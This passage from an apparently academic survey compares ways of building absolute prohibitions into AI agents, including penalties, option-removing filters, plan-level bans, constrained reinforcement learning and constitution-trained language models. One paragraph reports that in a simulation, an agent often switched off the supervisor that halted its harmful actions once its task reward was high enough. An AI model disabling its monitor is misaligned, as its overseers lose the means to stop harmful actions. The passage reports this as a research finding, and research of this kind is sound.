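None of these theories has to include the absolute prohibitions that Barrington recommends, so D'Alessandro's arguments don't refute him. D'Alessandro considers adding safety rules that outrank everything else, but doubts that this would be easy. Besides the usual difficulties with risk, he worries that the rules could conflict with the original theory. If promoting extinction is the only satisfactory way to fulfil the duty not to harm, and a safety rule forbids promoting it, he thinks it unclear what the machine should do. That depends on whether the duty not to harm is absolute.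 If it is very weighty but finite, the safety rule takes precedence and the machine doesn't promote extinction. If both are absolute, a filter leaves no permissible option. Designers can avoid this conflict by making only the safety rules absolute, although in such cases the machine would be forbidden to do what the rest of its morality requires.

### Penalising an option or removing it

A designer who wants to stop an agent from choosing a forbidden option can subtract a penalty from its score or take it off the list. The simplest case has one permitted option and one forbidden option:

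| Value of the permitted option | Value of the forbidden option | Penalty | Score of the forbidden option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 5 | forbidden |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | permitted |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 12 | forbidden |
| 3 | 20 | option removed | none | permitted |

Raising the penalty from 5 to 8 works only until the forbidden option becomes valuable enough to outweigh it. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves that any fixed penalty can be outweighed if there is no limit on how valuable a forbidden option can be. Multiplying the option's value by a small positive fraction doesn't help either, since at a fraction of 0.01, a value of 1,000 still counts as 10.

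A fixed penalty can work if the agent's values have known limits. If they all lie between −M and M, Balogh shows that the penalty must be greater than 2M. If M is 10, the worst case is a permitted option worth −10 and a forbidden one worth 10. A penalty of 20 would make them equal, and the agent might still choose the forbidden option, but 21 is enough. An agent that plans far ahead needs a larger penalty because its rewards accumulate. If it can receive between −1 and 1 at each step, and each later step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, its total can be anywhere from −100 to 100, so the penalty must exceed 200.

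Like removing the option, a formula that Balogh describes also works without such limits. It squeezes the scores of permitted options into the range between 1 and 2, and those of forbidden options into the range between 0 and 1, while keeping the order within each group. Every score is finite, yet a forbidden option always scores below a permitted one. A sufficiently large penalty has the same effect when values are limited. The guarantee depends on keeping the two groups' scores apart, whatever the size of any particular number.

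Balogh tested these ideas in a small simulated world where an agent can either do its own task or bring water to people who ask for it. Each person must get water within two steps, and the water may be poisoned. The agent's filter removes options that are too harmful. If every option is too harmful, the filter keeps the least harmful ones, so, like Barrington's model, it always permits at least one option.

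A filter may have to look ahead to prevent harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and somebody needs a drink within two steps. If the agent works on its own task now, nobody suffers yet, but at the next step it can only poison the person or leave them thirsty. If it replaces the water now, it can serve clean water in time. A filter that checked only for immediate harm would let the agent work on its own task first, even though every option after that is harmful. Balogh's filter checks which options each action leaves open, so it permits only replacing the water.

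The guarantee covers only what the filter classifies as harm. During training, a second program supervised the agent and ended its run whenever it proposed a harmful action. In a variant where the agent could switch the supervisor off, it often did so once the reward for its own task was high enough. This result supports Barrington's proposal for a separate ban on interfering with an off switch. The agent's world is also very simple, since the designer can list every kind of harm and the agent can predict what its actions may lead to.

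### Bans on plans and policies

An agent that plans ahead can apply a ban to a whole sequence of actions. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) represents deontology this way in a general model of moral reasoning with limited computing power. A sequence that obeys all the rules is scored by its total welfare, and one that breaks any rule scores −∞. This can save a lot of computation, because the agent only has to compare sequences that obey the rules. But the longer the sequence and the more people the agent considers, the more chances there are to break a rule, and Kanwal and colleagues note that eventually no permissible sequence may be left. An agent that plans only two steps ahead may find a sequence that obeys every rule, then discover at the third step that it has no permissible way to continue.

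Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the ethical theories caricatures, and do not test this one on an agent. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built and tested a method that applies a constraint while an agent is learning. The constraint is a statement about probability, for example that the agent must have at least a 0.85 chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The agent improves its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, as follows:

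1. It starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint.
2. In each state, it calculates the chance of satisfying the constraint after each available action, assuming that it follows its current policy from then on.
3. It discards the actions for which this chance is too low.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is better than its current action.
5. It repeats the process until nothing changes.

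Makarova and Abbas prove that the agent ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and that it cannot improve by changing its action in any single state. A better policy may still exist, but the agent would have to change several actions together to reach it. They tested the method on one environment with four states and another with six. In the larger one, with the hazard constraint above, the agent settled on an inferior policy. When they made it choose actions at random some of the time, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 trials.

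This method handles risk more openly than an absolute ban does, but it is not absolute. With a limit of 0.85, a policy is acceptable even if 15 per cent of the time it enters the hazard first. The method also drops the constraint in any state from which the agent can no longer satisfy it. That makes sense if the aim was to reach a place that is now out of reach. It would be a serious mistake for a ban on torture, because an agent that had already tortured one prisoner would be free to torture the next.

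The four approaches differ most when the agent has no way to comply:

| Approach | What happens to a forbidden option | What happens when the agent cannot comply |
|---|---|---|
| Barrington | It ranks below every option with a better rounded deontic weight. | The agent chooses the least serious violation, after rounding. |
| Balogh | The filter removes it. | The filter permits the least harmful options. |
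| Kanwal and colleagues | It scores −∞. | No admissible sequence is left. |
| Makarova and Abbas | The agent discards it while learning. | The constraint no longer restricts the agent. |

Only the approach of Kanwal and colleagues keeps a prohibition in force even when the agent cannot comply, and in that case it gives the agent no guidance. This difference rarely matters for a ban on torture alone, but matters much more if designers add absolute duties to rescue people or to shut down.

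### Language models trained on ethical constitutions

Language models generate text, usually without choosing from a short list of options with known values. Developers can instead train them on examples of good answers. In one method, a model criticises and rewrites harmful answers using a written set of principles, called a constitution, and developers then train a model on the improved answers.

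*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare four constitutions. One is consequentialist, one is based on virtue ethics, and one treats the model as a subordinate whose goals humans should set. The fourth is deontological and broadly Kantian. Its rules are categorical, holding regardless of the consequences, and it forbids anyone to treat people merely as instruments. On that principle, torturing a prisoner for information would be wrong however many lives it might save.

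They first trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be helpful, without any safety training. They then trained separate versions on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples were ordinary helpful answers. For the other half, a larger model had used one of the constitutions to rewrite answers to harmful requests. Some versions were trained on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on harassment or only on illegal activity.

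On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the original model gave unsafe answers more than 90 per cent of the time. Every constitution greatly reduced this rate. Even the worst of the narrowly trained versions, a subordinate model trained only on harassment, gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often. With broad training, the virtue model was the safest, the deontological and consequentialist models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. With training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. So the categorical rules gave the deontological model no general advantage in safety.

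A second test used 360 statements, divided equally among four ethical outlooks. Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether each was something they would say, and used another model, Claude, to judge whether the answers expressed agreement. One statement claimed a duty to follow certain moral rules without considering the consequences. The deontological models agreed strongly with statements of this kind and agreed least with utilitarian ones. The consequentialist models moved in the opposite direction. Del Pinal and colleagues also gave each model a score out of 8 for how well its answers matched its own constitution:

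| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

These scores come from rankings, so a difference of one or two points may reflect only a small difference in the answers. The virtue result is also less impressive than it looks, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

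The statements test whether a model endorses a ban, not whether it obeys one. A person can sincerely say that torture is always wrong and still order it when a bomb is about to go off. HarmBench tests how models respond to harmful requests, but Del Pinal and colleagues point out that all reasonable ethical theories tend to recommend the same responses there. For example, a consequentialist and an absolutist would both refuse to help somebody harass a neighbour. To find out whether a model treats a ban as absolute, researchers would have to put it in situations where obeying the ban has bad consequences, make those consequences worse step by step, and record what the model does.

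Even a model that passed every such test would not have the guarantee that a filter provides, because training on examples makes answers more or less likely but doesn't remove any of them. Developers who want that guarantee need a separate component that recognises forbidden actions when the model proposes them and blocks them.
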